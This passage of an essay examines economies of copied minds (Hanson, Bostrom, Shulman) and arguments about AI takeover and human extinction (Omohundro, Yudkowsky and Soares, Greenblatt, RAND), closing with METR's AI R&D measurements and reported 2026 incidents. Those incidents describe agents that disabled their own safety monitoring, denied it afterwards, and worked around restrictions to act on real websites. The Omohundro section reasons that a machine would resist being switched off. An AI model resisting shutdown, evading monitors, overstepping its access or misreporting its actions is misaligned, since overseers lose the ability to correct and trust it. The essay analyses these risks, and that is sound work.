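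Few people today would choose to live on subsistence wages, but Hanson argued that those few would get most of the copies, so their values would soon become the norm. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people willing to live cheaply, since they would be most likely to repay. Attitudes to death would also change, because someone who thinks losing a day-old copy is no worse than forgetting a drunken party can take risky jobs that others refuse. Hanson didn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible or to copy themselves recklessly, because a lineage that makes copies at a loss eventually runs out of money. Leisure would survive to the extent that it made workers more productive.

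### People who live on their investments

Falling wages need not make humans poor. In the example with an elasticity of one, clients get ten times as much legal work for the same money, and the $50,000 an hour now goes to whoever owns the computers. Humans own everything when the process starts, so Hanson advised people to save more and spread their savings widely, and suggested letting them trade part of their future wages for shares in a fund. In *The Age of Em*, he assumed that the economy doubles every month and expected most humans to retire comfortably on their investments.

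At that rate, even small savings would be enough. If $10,000 grew in line with the economy, it would be worth about $41 million after a year. But people with no savings would have nothing, and the poorest half of humanity owns only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. Hanson told Gizmodo, in *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, that people without assets might or might not get charity from other humans. He said that charity from emulations might consist mainly of offering to turn these people into emulations too.

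The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib, thought it absurd that the economy would double every month. He expected planning laws, scarce materials and slow human workers to hold growth back, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present rate. If growth rose from 3 to 6 per cent a year and investments did no better, $10,000 would bring in $600 a year. Cheap copies alone would be enough to make wages collapse, but people with small savings could retire comfortably only if the economy also grew explosively.

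It also requires emulations to respect human property. Hanson argued in 1994 that they probably would, for the same reasons that short people don't band together to kill tall people. The rebels would have to worry about which group would be next, and they have close friends among the tall. Slaves and segregated minorities have rebelled more often, so he wanted emulations to live, work and trade among humans, and he warned against treating them as property or banishing them to space. *The Age of Em* compares humans to today's retirees, whom others don't rob en masse, partly because the laws that protect retirees' savings also protect everyone else's.

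Caplan objected that emulations could live through thousands of years of their own time in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40 per cent per human year, which implies roughly 100 generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰² ≈ 0.4). With a tenth of the risk per generation, the chance would still reach 40 per cent in about ten human years. But the calculation gives every generation the same independent chance, and laws that had lasted for a thousand generations might be harder to overturn than new ones.

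In the end Caplan didn't expect a revolt, because he thought employers would copy only the most docile people. That would make a rebellion less likely, but it wouldn't protect humans from whoever gave the workforce its orders. Bostrom added that robbery need not involve violence, because the more productive side could gradually win laws in its favour. For humans to die out in this scenario, they would have to lose their investments as well as their wages, and everyone with money would have to be unwilling to support them.

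### What competition could remove

Even if the law protected every human, competition could change the emulations. Bostrom described two ways this might happen but did not claim that either was likely.

In the first, emulations outsource their own minds. Researchers learn to separate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An emulation then has little reason to know arithmetic when it can rent time on an arithmetic module, and it might rent modules for language and personal decisions too. Emulations that insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose business to those that don't. Eventually there may be an intricate and productive economy with no complete minds left in it, and perhaps nobody who feels anything. Bostrom allowed that human-sized minds might turn out to be efficient, because a language module may work well only with the reasoning module it developed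 with, but he saw no strong reason to count on this.

In the second, the workers stay conscious but lose everything that makes life enjoyable. Humour, friendship, sport and art helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but in an economy of copies, the most successful way of life might be nonstop drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom doubted that play would survive as a form of display, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Many such displays exist to attract mates, but emulations reproduce by copying. If an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that would also prove its quality more efficiently than a song or a party. And plenty of displays that require effort or risk, such as gang fights, have no value in themselves.

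Moving into space would not relieve the pressure for long. Even if settlers spread in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they control grows only with the cube of time, while a population of copies can grow exponentially. The table uses a density of 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year, from Sandberg's settlement report, and assumes that the solar system is full at the start.

| Years after departure | Solar systems within reach | Solar systems needed at 1% growth a year |
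|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17,000 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 17 million | 21,000 |
| 2,000 | 134 million | 440 million |
| 10,000 | 17 billion | 10⁴³ |

Growth of 1 per cent a year would outpace the supply of new stars in less than 1,900 years, and Bostrom thought emulations might double their numbers in days. No welfare system could guarantee each of them a decent income while letting them copy themselves freely. He preferred taxing outsourced minds and subsidizing whole ones to banning outsourcing, because a ban would also lose the benefits of outsourcing. He doubted that private generosity would be enough, because even if a million people all wanted happy minds to exist in the far future, each could reasonably leave the others to pay for them.

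### Copies that agree to be deleted

Shulman thought that the winners in such an economy would be groups of related copies, which he called superorganisms, whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group. Such a group could save a worker's state at her sharpest moment of the week, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards, so that no copy would be tired or bored. Shulman guessed that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks lasting less than an hour. The group could also try different ways of teaching a skill on thousands of copies, keep the best student and delete the rest.

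Suppose a superorganism gets three times as much work out of each hour of computing as a copy who refuses deletion. Competition among superorganisms lowers the price of work until an hour's output earns them just $5, the cost of the hardware. The copy earns $1.67 an hour, so she can't pay for the computer she runs on and loses her place, even if nobody wishes her harm.

Finding people willing to join might not be hard. Shulman cited a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive, though in that case only one version of you goes on living. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death.

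Shulman also thought that superorganisms would be dangerous in war. He imagined a country that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own people in the retaliation. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary citizens, but a superorganism could replace its losses from saved copies as soon as it had enough computers, so it might consider the attack worthwhile. Hanson, by contrast, had written in 1994 that emulations had no clear military implications beyond cheaper labour and the risks of a sudden change.

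But the same loyalty could help rivals keep the peace. Two distrustful countries could send joint teams of inspectors, with copies from both sides running inside a program that each side had checked. The inspectors could report violations only in short public messages, which would make it hard to smuggle secrets in code. Afterwards the team would return to its saved state and forget everything else it had seen. Agreements like this could eventually unite the world's powers into a singleton.

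A singleton could restrain competition on Earth and prevent a race to colonize space, but it could also be a permanent tyranny. Shulman pointed out that each resident could be watched by a loyal copy, and that replacing the copies regularly would keep them from changing their minds. Such a regime might avoid the disloyal soldiers and succession problems that threatened past dictatorships. He wanted people to choose and test the first emulations carefully because their values might last.

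### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson answered in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He agreed that copies of one well-trained worker would cooperate more easily, but saw no reason for this to produce groups the size of a civilization. The parts of a brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and members of a firm more closely than citizens of a nation, which suggests that agreement gets harder as groups grow. Copies that keep returning to one saved state also learn less. If they instead adapt to different jobs, it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into a single mind.

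Hanson thought that property and contracts could provide most of the benefits Shulman described. Before a copy exists, the original can agree that the copy's life will end when it can no longer support itself. Farmers have long faced starvation if they could not support themselves, without sharing their neighbours' values.

This is a strong objection to the idea that superorganisms would take over the labour market. The copy who can earn only $1.67 might still lose her place, but her replacement could be working under an ordinary contract. The objection is weaker against a singleton, because no court can enforce a contract between two hostile states, and Shulman's inspection scheme needs only two groups of trustworthy inspectors, not one group that fills the world. Hanson's point about learning does apply to the inspectors, however, since they may fall for the same trick each time if they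 forget every visit.

### Whether such successors would be a loss

Caplan complained that Hanson settles this question in *The Age of Em* by his choice of words. Hanson asks readers to imagine the lives of their "descendants", by which he mostly means emulations, but Caplan thought almost everyone would take the word to mean biological humans. Hanson also observes that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few centuries ago, have lived near subsistence. This did not reassure Caplan, because a parent who learned that her child would be that poor would not feel better for knowing how common it was.

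Hanson stressed that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, sickness or exhaustion, and that they could have excellent entertainment when they weren't working. He thought employers would rarely use pain, because they rarely use it in modern jobs. Caplan answered that modern workers can quit. Fear was a powerful motive for Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit.

Hughes objected to letting the market decide how emulations live, not to emulations themselves. He proposed that nobody should work more than 50 hours a week and that every emulation should keep at least 30 per cent of its processing time for itself. Hanson replied with an example in which the law sets a minimum wage of $100 a year and hardware costs $1. A man who needs 10,000 workers can pay a million dollars, or he can secretly run 10,000 copies of himself, who won't report him, for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding them.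 To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in every country that could run an emulation. Both men agreed that this would require global governance.

Hanson and Hughes disagreed about the people such a law would prevent from existing. The $100 that supports one emulation at the legal wage could support a hundred if each were paid only what it costs to run. Hanson counted the missing lives as a loss, provided they would have been worth living. He had never been troubled by what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a small and happy one. Hughes held that people who don't exist have no rights, so limiting copies wrongs nobody.

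Hanson's economic argument weakens his moral one. On his account, competition selects emulations who value life even when it is hard, but a mind can be very attached to a life that isn't good. He might reply that each emulation is the best judge of its own life, but an emulation's judgment is weaker evidence when lenders have selected it for having low standards for a good life.

All of this assumes that emulations have experiences. Hanson thought many people would believe they do, because an emulation would have to act as if it had feelings. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, an essay in Scientific American, treats doubt about whether they do as a reason not to upload people at all. If emulations feel nothing, the result is the society Bostrom described, in which nobody is conscious, even though every worker still tells jokes and remembers a childhood.

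### Whether emulation would be safer early

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would probably be safer the sooner it arrived. If computers are still slow and expensive when scientists first copy a brain, emulations will be too costly to replace many people, and society can adapt as prices fall. If an emulation cost $500 an hour at first and the price halved every two years, it would take about 13 years to reach $5 an hour. If researchers finished the scanning technology when computers were already that cheap, society would not have those 13 years to adapt. Hanson made a similar argument in 1994, adding that delay would help the first few people copied to fill almost every job before anyone else could compete.

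Eckersley and Sandberg suggested, with less confidence, that it might be better to scan brains before fully understanding them, because more people would then be among the first emulations. According to the forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the order of discovery is also a concern because emulation research could reveal how parts of the brain work, and AI developers could use this knowledge to build something dangerous before anyone had finished emulating a whole brain.

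Much also depends on computer security. If owners can protect their processors, emulations and human investors can both keep their property, and Eckersley and Sandberg thought it would be safer to develop the technology openly. But if computing time is easy to steal, openness would help the thieves. Hanson had written that an emulation who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slavery.

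### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody has emulated any animal's brain in full. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, this would require recording the activity of neurons in a living brain, mapping the connections between them after death, and building a model that fits both. They count an emulation as covering the whole brain if it includes at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons.

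| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map at the level of single synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | about ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | less than a millionth of the brain |

Mapping a brain's wiring has become much cheaper. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on young zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Recording neural activity is further behind. No one has recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings of the worm cover about half. Recordings are needed because a wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds.

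*The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fruit fly neurons to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. The model could not form memories, so it could not learn. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals*, presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, and hobbyists soon used it to play video games. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, wrote that nobody has uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from sensing to moving, and that the fly that played a rhythm game had learned one track and barely used its eyes.

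Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, given enough funding. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), he guessed that the first mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though the human one could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, using 14,000 graphics processors. But they guessed the wiring from a coarse brain scan, gave each neuron too few connections, and simulated only about five minutes of brain activity, at 1/120 of natural speed.

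Schons estimates that even a simple human model would need about 20,000 processors today and would still run slowly. If each processor rents for $2 an hour, the emulated lawyer would cost $40,000 an hour instead of $5. If that price halved every two years, it would reach $50 around 2045 and $5 around 2052. An emulation that arrived in the late 2040s could therefore be cheaper than a human lawyer from the start, without the slow transition that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for.

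Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not have any particular person's memories or skills. Someone would have to train a generic emulation for each profession, such as law. That would delay Hanson's scenario without preventing it, because only one emulation per profession would need training and it could then be copied.

### Copies of ordinary AI systems

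Hanson's 1994 forecast depended on emulations arriving before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. Saad (2025) contrasted the impressive progress of AI companies with modest progress on detailed emulations of the human brain, which may be decades away. A 2026 forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, argues that emulations will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work.

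The argument about wages requires only workers that can be copied for the price of the hardware, so it also applies to AI systems, which already meet that condition. They don't have to agree to be copied, and no one has to find the rare person who will work for almost nothing. Hanson wrote that having loyal human-level AIs would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, which would leave hardly any point in working. He gave the same advice about spreading one's savings in case AI came before emulations.

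AI systems can't yet do every part of every job. This limits the fall in human pay, because cheap copies can make the part still done by humans more valuable. If AI drafts contracts for almost nothing but a human still has to negotiate them, demand for negotiators may rise. The price of AI work can also stay above the cost of hardware while only a few companies own the best systems. Hanson's result applies fully only when machines can do the whole job and sellers compete.

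Present systems also resemble Shulman's superorganisms in that a company can start any number of copies from the same saved state and end each one when its task is done. But the copies wouldn't necessarily act together. Hanson's reply to Shulman, that even identical values don't guarantee good coordination, applies to them too.

Such systems are much harder to describe as our descendants. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. It could imitate her style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event she had never written about, it would probably make up a memory. A true emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. Hanson's case for welcoming emulations relies on their having experiences very like ours, and copying human writing gives much weaker grounds for expecting that than copying a brain does.

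## One superintelligence that does not value people

In Hanson's economy of copied minds, humans could live on their investments as long as the emulations respected the law. Nobody could enforce a law against a superintelligence that had taken control of the world. Human survival would then depend on the machine's goals and on what it would have to give up to spare people. Different writers developed parts of the case for expecting extinction over about half a century.

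### The argument in steps

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Progress could slow down instead if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find.

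In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that machines with very different goals would seek many of the same things. A machine can prove theorems or cure diseases faster with more energy and more computers, and it can do neither if somebody has switched it off. Suppose a machine values completing its plans at U and thinks people will stop it with probability p. It then gains pU by making sure that they can't, so it will do so whenever it would lose less than pU by doing so, even if it doesn't hate people or fear death. But this calculation assumes that the machine cares about what happens after the moment when someone would stop it. A machine whose goals included obeying an order to stop would gain nothing by resisting one.

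The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine therefore need not be kind. Even if there are moral truths, it could know them all and not care. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect that the machines people build will be indifferent to people.

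A superintelligence that does not value people would endanger them for two reasons. It could use the Earth's material and the sunlight that reaches it, and people might interfere with its plans. In the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argued that people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which gives the first a reason to kill them.

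### Yudkowsky and Soares

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the strongest current statement of the argument. The book argues that people should expect indifference from machines built with present methods.

Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its answers score well, and its goals are a by-product of this process rather than something they choose directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans entirely by how many descendants they left, yet humans invented contraception and enjoy sweeteners that contain no calories. Similarly, an AI rewarded for pleasing its users might end up wanting something that only happened to go with pleasing them during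 training. If it later found a better way to get that thing, it would no longer need the users.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that developers get only one try. Developers can study and correct weak AIs, but the first AI able to defeat humanity will be in a situation that no earlier test reproduced, and a mistake at that point would leave nobody to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban superintelligence by treaty.

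The philosopher William MacAskill thought the comparison with evolution was loose, because developers, unlike evolution, can watch an AI in a vast number of situations and retrain it. He also saw a large gap between an AI with slightly wrong goals and one that would try to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that retraining corrects only the behaviour developers can see, and that a clever enough machine would behave well until it no longer had to.

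Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book relies on a sudden leap in ability without arguing for one. If AIs improve gradually, people can learn from failures that don't kill them. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that even gradual progress must cross the line between AIs that could not defeat humanity and AIs that could. That is true if anyone builds a superintelligence, but Collier's objection still matters because people who approach the line slowly will know much more about their machines when they reach it.

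Yudkowsky had expressed the certainty in the book's title before it was published. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for the website Lawfare, recalled that he had written in April 2022 that survival was "unattainable". The argument for danger does not depend on that certainty. If MacAskill is right that developers can correct many of the problems they see, extinction could still be likely enough to worry about without being the expected result.

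### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Some optimists think that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The share of the Sun's light that the Earth intercepts is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance:

πR² / 4πd² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

If the swarm of mirrors that Armstrong and Sandberg proposed completely surrounded the Sun, the Earth would get almost no direct sunlight. Most of the dimming would come in the last two or three years of construction, and the Earth's surface would freeze within months. Because the Earth is so small (6,400 kilometres in radius) and so far from the Sun (150 million kilometres), leaving a gap for its sunlight would reduce the energy the swarm collects by less than a billionth.

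| What the superintelligence would give up | Cost |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that the Earth intercepts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light |
| A clear ring along the whole of the Earth's orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's light |
| Enough power to run eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's light |
| The matter in the Earth | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of the Sun's mass |
| One year's delay in leaving for other galaxies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the reachable galaxies |

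If the mirrors can't move aside as the Earth orbits, a whole ring must be left open to let sunlight reach it. The figure for the power human bodies need comes from Yudkowsky, who noted that a human runs on about 100 watts, so a machine with the goal of keeping people alive could do it without keeping the Earth habitable.

For an AI with plans beyond the solar system, the biggest drawback of keeping humans alive may be the delay. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thought that keeping them alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, he thought. Ord's estimate that one part in five billion of the galaxies moves out of reach each year supports him.

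But an AI loses little by delaying only if it has no rivals. If two AIs start from the same solar system, the one that stops for a month to look after humans could lose nearly everything to the other.

A superintelligence could also lose far more to human interference than it would lose in sunlight. Suppose it saw one chance in a million that free humans would build a rival able to take half of everything. By leaving them free, it would lose 5 × 10⁻⁷ of its expected resources, about a thousand times as much as it would lose in sunlight. Killing everyone would remove the risk, but taking away their chip factories would remove nearly all of it. Soares's question is therefore a better reason to expect a superintelligence to take people's power than to kill them.

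### Slight concern

In a comment on Soares's post, Paul Christiano guessed that killing humans could increase an AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. Because the gain was so small, he thought extinction was far from certain. He considered a takeover reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the probability nearer to 50 per cent than to 99.

If sparing people takes up a billionth of all available resources, an AI needs to care about them only slightly more than that to do it. Greenblatt gave several reasons why an AI might spare them. Training on human writing and instructions could leave it with some concern for humans. It might also expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive. He also considered acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, humans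 in another part of reality who had kept control of their own AI might use a little of their wealth to reward AIs that spare people, if they could predict which ones did.

Yudkowsky had answered part of this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay published by MIRI. He compared the Earth's share of sunlight to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he won't send it to a stranger who asks unless he has some other reason to. Even if he gave away his whole fortune in random gifts of $77, he would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

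Yudkowsky also doubted that trade with a superintelligence would keep people safe. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for Sylvania's hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45 hours. But Ricardo's result assumes that both countries go on existing. It did not protect horses when cars arrived, because a horse's work could be worth less than its hay. Trade would protect people only if they could do more for a superintelligence with their sunlight than it could do with the same sunlight itself, which Yudkowsky thought would be very odd.

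Yudkowsky and Greenblatt agree on the arithmetic. In his essay, Yudkowsky rejects the claim that an AI would spare the Earth merely because the solar system is large, but he accepts that an AI that wanted people to live could easily give up the resources needed. He and Greenblatt disagree about whether current training methods would leave an AI with any such wish.

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care about humans even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. He reasoned that training would have to be precise to produce concern for real, living humans, and that developers who managed it would probably have prevented the takeover too. An AI that narrowly missed this target could be useless to us if, for example, it filled its computers with crude simulated people who praise its work all day. This is a serious difficulty for Greenblatt, since the AIs he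 is discussing are by definition ones whose training went badly wrong. However, training that fails to make an AI obedient can still leave a trace of what it was meant to teach, and Greenblatt's argument needs a trace of only a billionth.

Greenblatt also listed cases in which slight concern would not be enough:

- An impatient AI might value a month's delay at far more than a millionth of what it stands to gain. (He added that impatient AIs have less reason to take over in the first place, and more reason to accept a deal.)
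- Rival AIs might be unable to stop competing, so that whichever one spared people fell behind.
- An AI might simply never get round to it. People and companies are bad at looking after aims that matter to them only a tiny bit.

### How many people would die

Greenblatt guessed at probabilities for these considerations. By a takeover he meant that AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, other than through deals that they then honour. He thought AIs that took over would be 85 per cent likely to have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, and that a slight motive would be 80 per cent likely to work. Together these give about a 70 per cent chance that humans survive for this reason. He then raised the odds of survival somewhat, because an AI might care about humans more than slightly or might not want rapid industrial growth.

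| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| An AI that wants to kill people, or to change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself | 25% of people, on average | 5% |
| All causes | about 50% of people, on average | about 25% |

(The row for the takeover itself assumes that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone.)

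An AI's slight concern for people does little to prevent deaths during a takeover. An AI that is only just strong enough to win may kill people to improve its chances, and failed attempts by other AIs might kill many more. An overwhelmingly powerful AI could take control without needing to kill anyone, so a weaker AI could be deadlier at this stage.

The estimate is very sensitive to the 85 per cent. If the commenter is right and the figure is 15 per cent, the same multiplication leaves only a 12 per cent chance that a slight motive exists and works, and expansion would probably kill everyone. Nobody can measure this number for a machine that doesn't exist yet. Greenblatt's notes do show that someone can think takeover likely while giving extinction a much lower probability.

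### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that advises on national security, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with two colleagues in May 2025. The team used published work and RAND's own specialists to examine whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate interference with the climate. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they started from the hypothesis that no scenario makes AI conclusively a threat to the whole species, and then tried to disprove it.

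The team found that humans would be hard to eliminate because they are numerous, widespread and adaptable. A catastrophe that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. The team did not think nuclear war would be enough to cause extinction. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change, and thought extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. He did not recommend shutting down AI research.

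According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND researchers found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: extinction as an objective, control of important machinery in the physical world, the ability to win people's help or deceive them while hiding what it was doing, and a way to keep running without humans to maintain it. They concluded that extinction was not plausible unless somebody intended it.

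The RAND team studied attacks on a world in which humans still run the economy and can respond, so its result does not necessarily contradict Yudkowsky and Greenblatt, who expect people to die mainly as a side effect. In the scenario that worries Yudkowsky, the AI has already won and its own industry is using up the sunlight, so it has no need to hunt down the last 800,000 people. RAND's result is good evidence that an AI could not easily kill everyone soon after turning against us, but it is little evidence about what would happen decades after humans had lost control.

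Being able to run without human maintainers may be the most useful of the four conditions, because people can check whether AI has met it. But an AI could take power before it meets this condition and make people keep working for it.

### How fast AI is improving AI

Good's intelligence explosion was speculation for sixty years, but researchers can now measure parts of it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic in the second half of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that since October 2025 the company had improved its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate comes from the main measure, an index that combines scores from many tests.

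METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing used for training did not explain it. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Readers can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative to keep it from competitors.

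Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling might imply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Better software is only one source of progress, since companies also use more computing power, so she estimated that research on software must be going two to three times as fast to double the total. That research needs both labour and computers for experiments. If both matter equally, its speed is proportional to

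√(labour × computing for experiments)

With the same computers, doubling the pace therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raised her estimate to roughly ten because the easiest discoveries come first, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

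The same square root is a reason to be cautious about the extrapolation, because each further doubling in the speed of software research would require four times as much labour unless the company also got more computers. AI can supply labour very quickly, so this might not hold the research back for long. METR did not find a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's analysis of bottlenecks is among the parts that Anthropic redacted.

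Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results for public models. METR measures tasks, most of them in software, by how long they take a skilled human. The length of task that the best models can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months, and has reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. Models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

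Good's feedback loop has therefore started, but humans are still part of it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, though it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. These measurements do not show what goals the models have, but they suggest that people may have less time to find out than most forecasters had assumed.

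### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Reports of AI agents acting on their own are closer to Omohundro's part of the argument. OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October it reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). OpenAI suggested that this could be harmless over-persistence, but it had no explanation it found satisfactory.

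Anthropic published two reports that month. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Anthropic's model Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, sometimes by working around a restriction. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than earlier incidents. Two weeks later, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. In 9 of 43 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

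The rate in the British test, nine runs in 43 or 21 per cent, is not a good guide to how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use, because the test involved hacking from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records of its models' activity, which found only four incidents comparable in severity to those the company was investigating, all of them already known. That figure is not a good guide either, because in most of the recorded activity the models probably had no chance to do damage.

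Yudkowsky had expected this kind of behaviour. His essay on sunlight describes a 2024 OpenAI model that was given a broken security test and worked around the fault to get the answer. He argued that such persistence comes with the ability to solve hard problems, because training rewards a model for checking its work and trying again. The incidents of 2026 support this argument. An agent that weakens its monitoring to finish a task is treating oversight as an obstacle, much as Omohundro predicted.

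The incidents are weaker evidence that the agents don't care about people. No report described an agent seeking power for a purpose of its own that outlasted the task. In the four incidents Anthropic found in its records, the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor security and two faults in the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The motivated reasoning is slightly hopeful, since a model with no regard for a rule would hardly need an excuse to break it. But it also suggests that a superintelligence that cared a little about people might find an excuse to harm them.

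Christiano helped to invent the training of AI from human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. His forecast is an informed judgment, but he did not quantify "high". Combined with his earlier comment, the forecast implies that the chance of billions of deaths is around half the chance of a takeover, and that the chance of extinction is lower still.

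### One ruler and no race

A superintelligence that ruled alone, called a singleton, would have no rivals, so it would be among the owners of the reachable universe least likely to waste resources in a race. It could choose the speed that reached the most galaxies for the least fuel, and it would never need to send a second fleet to overtake a rival's. If energy is worth more in a colder universe, it could wait to use it. It would have to keep its distant copies loyal, but the error-correcting storage that Finnveden described would help.

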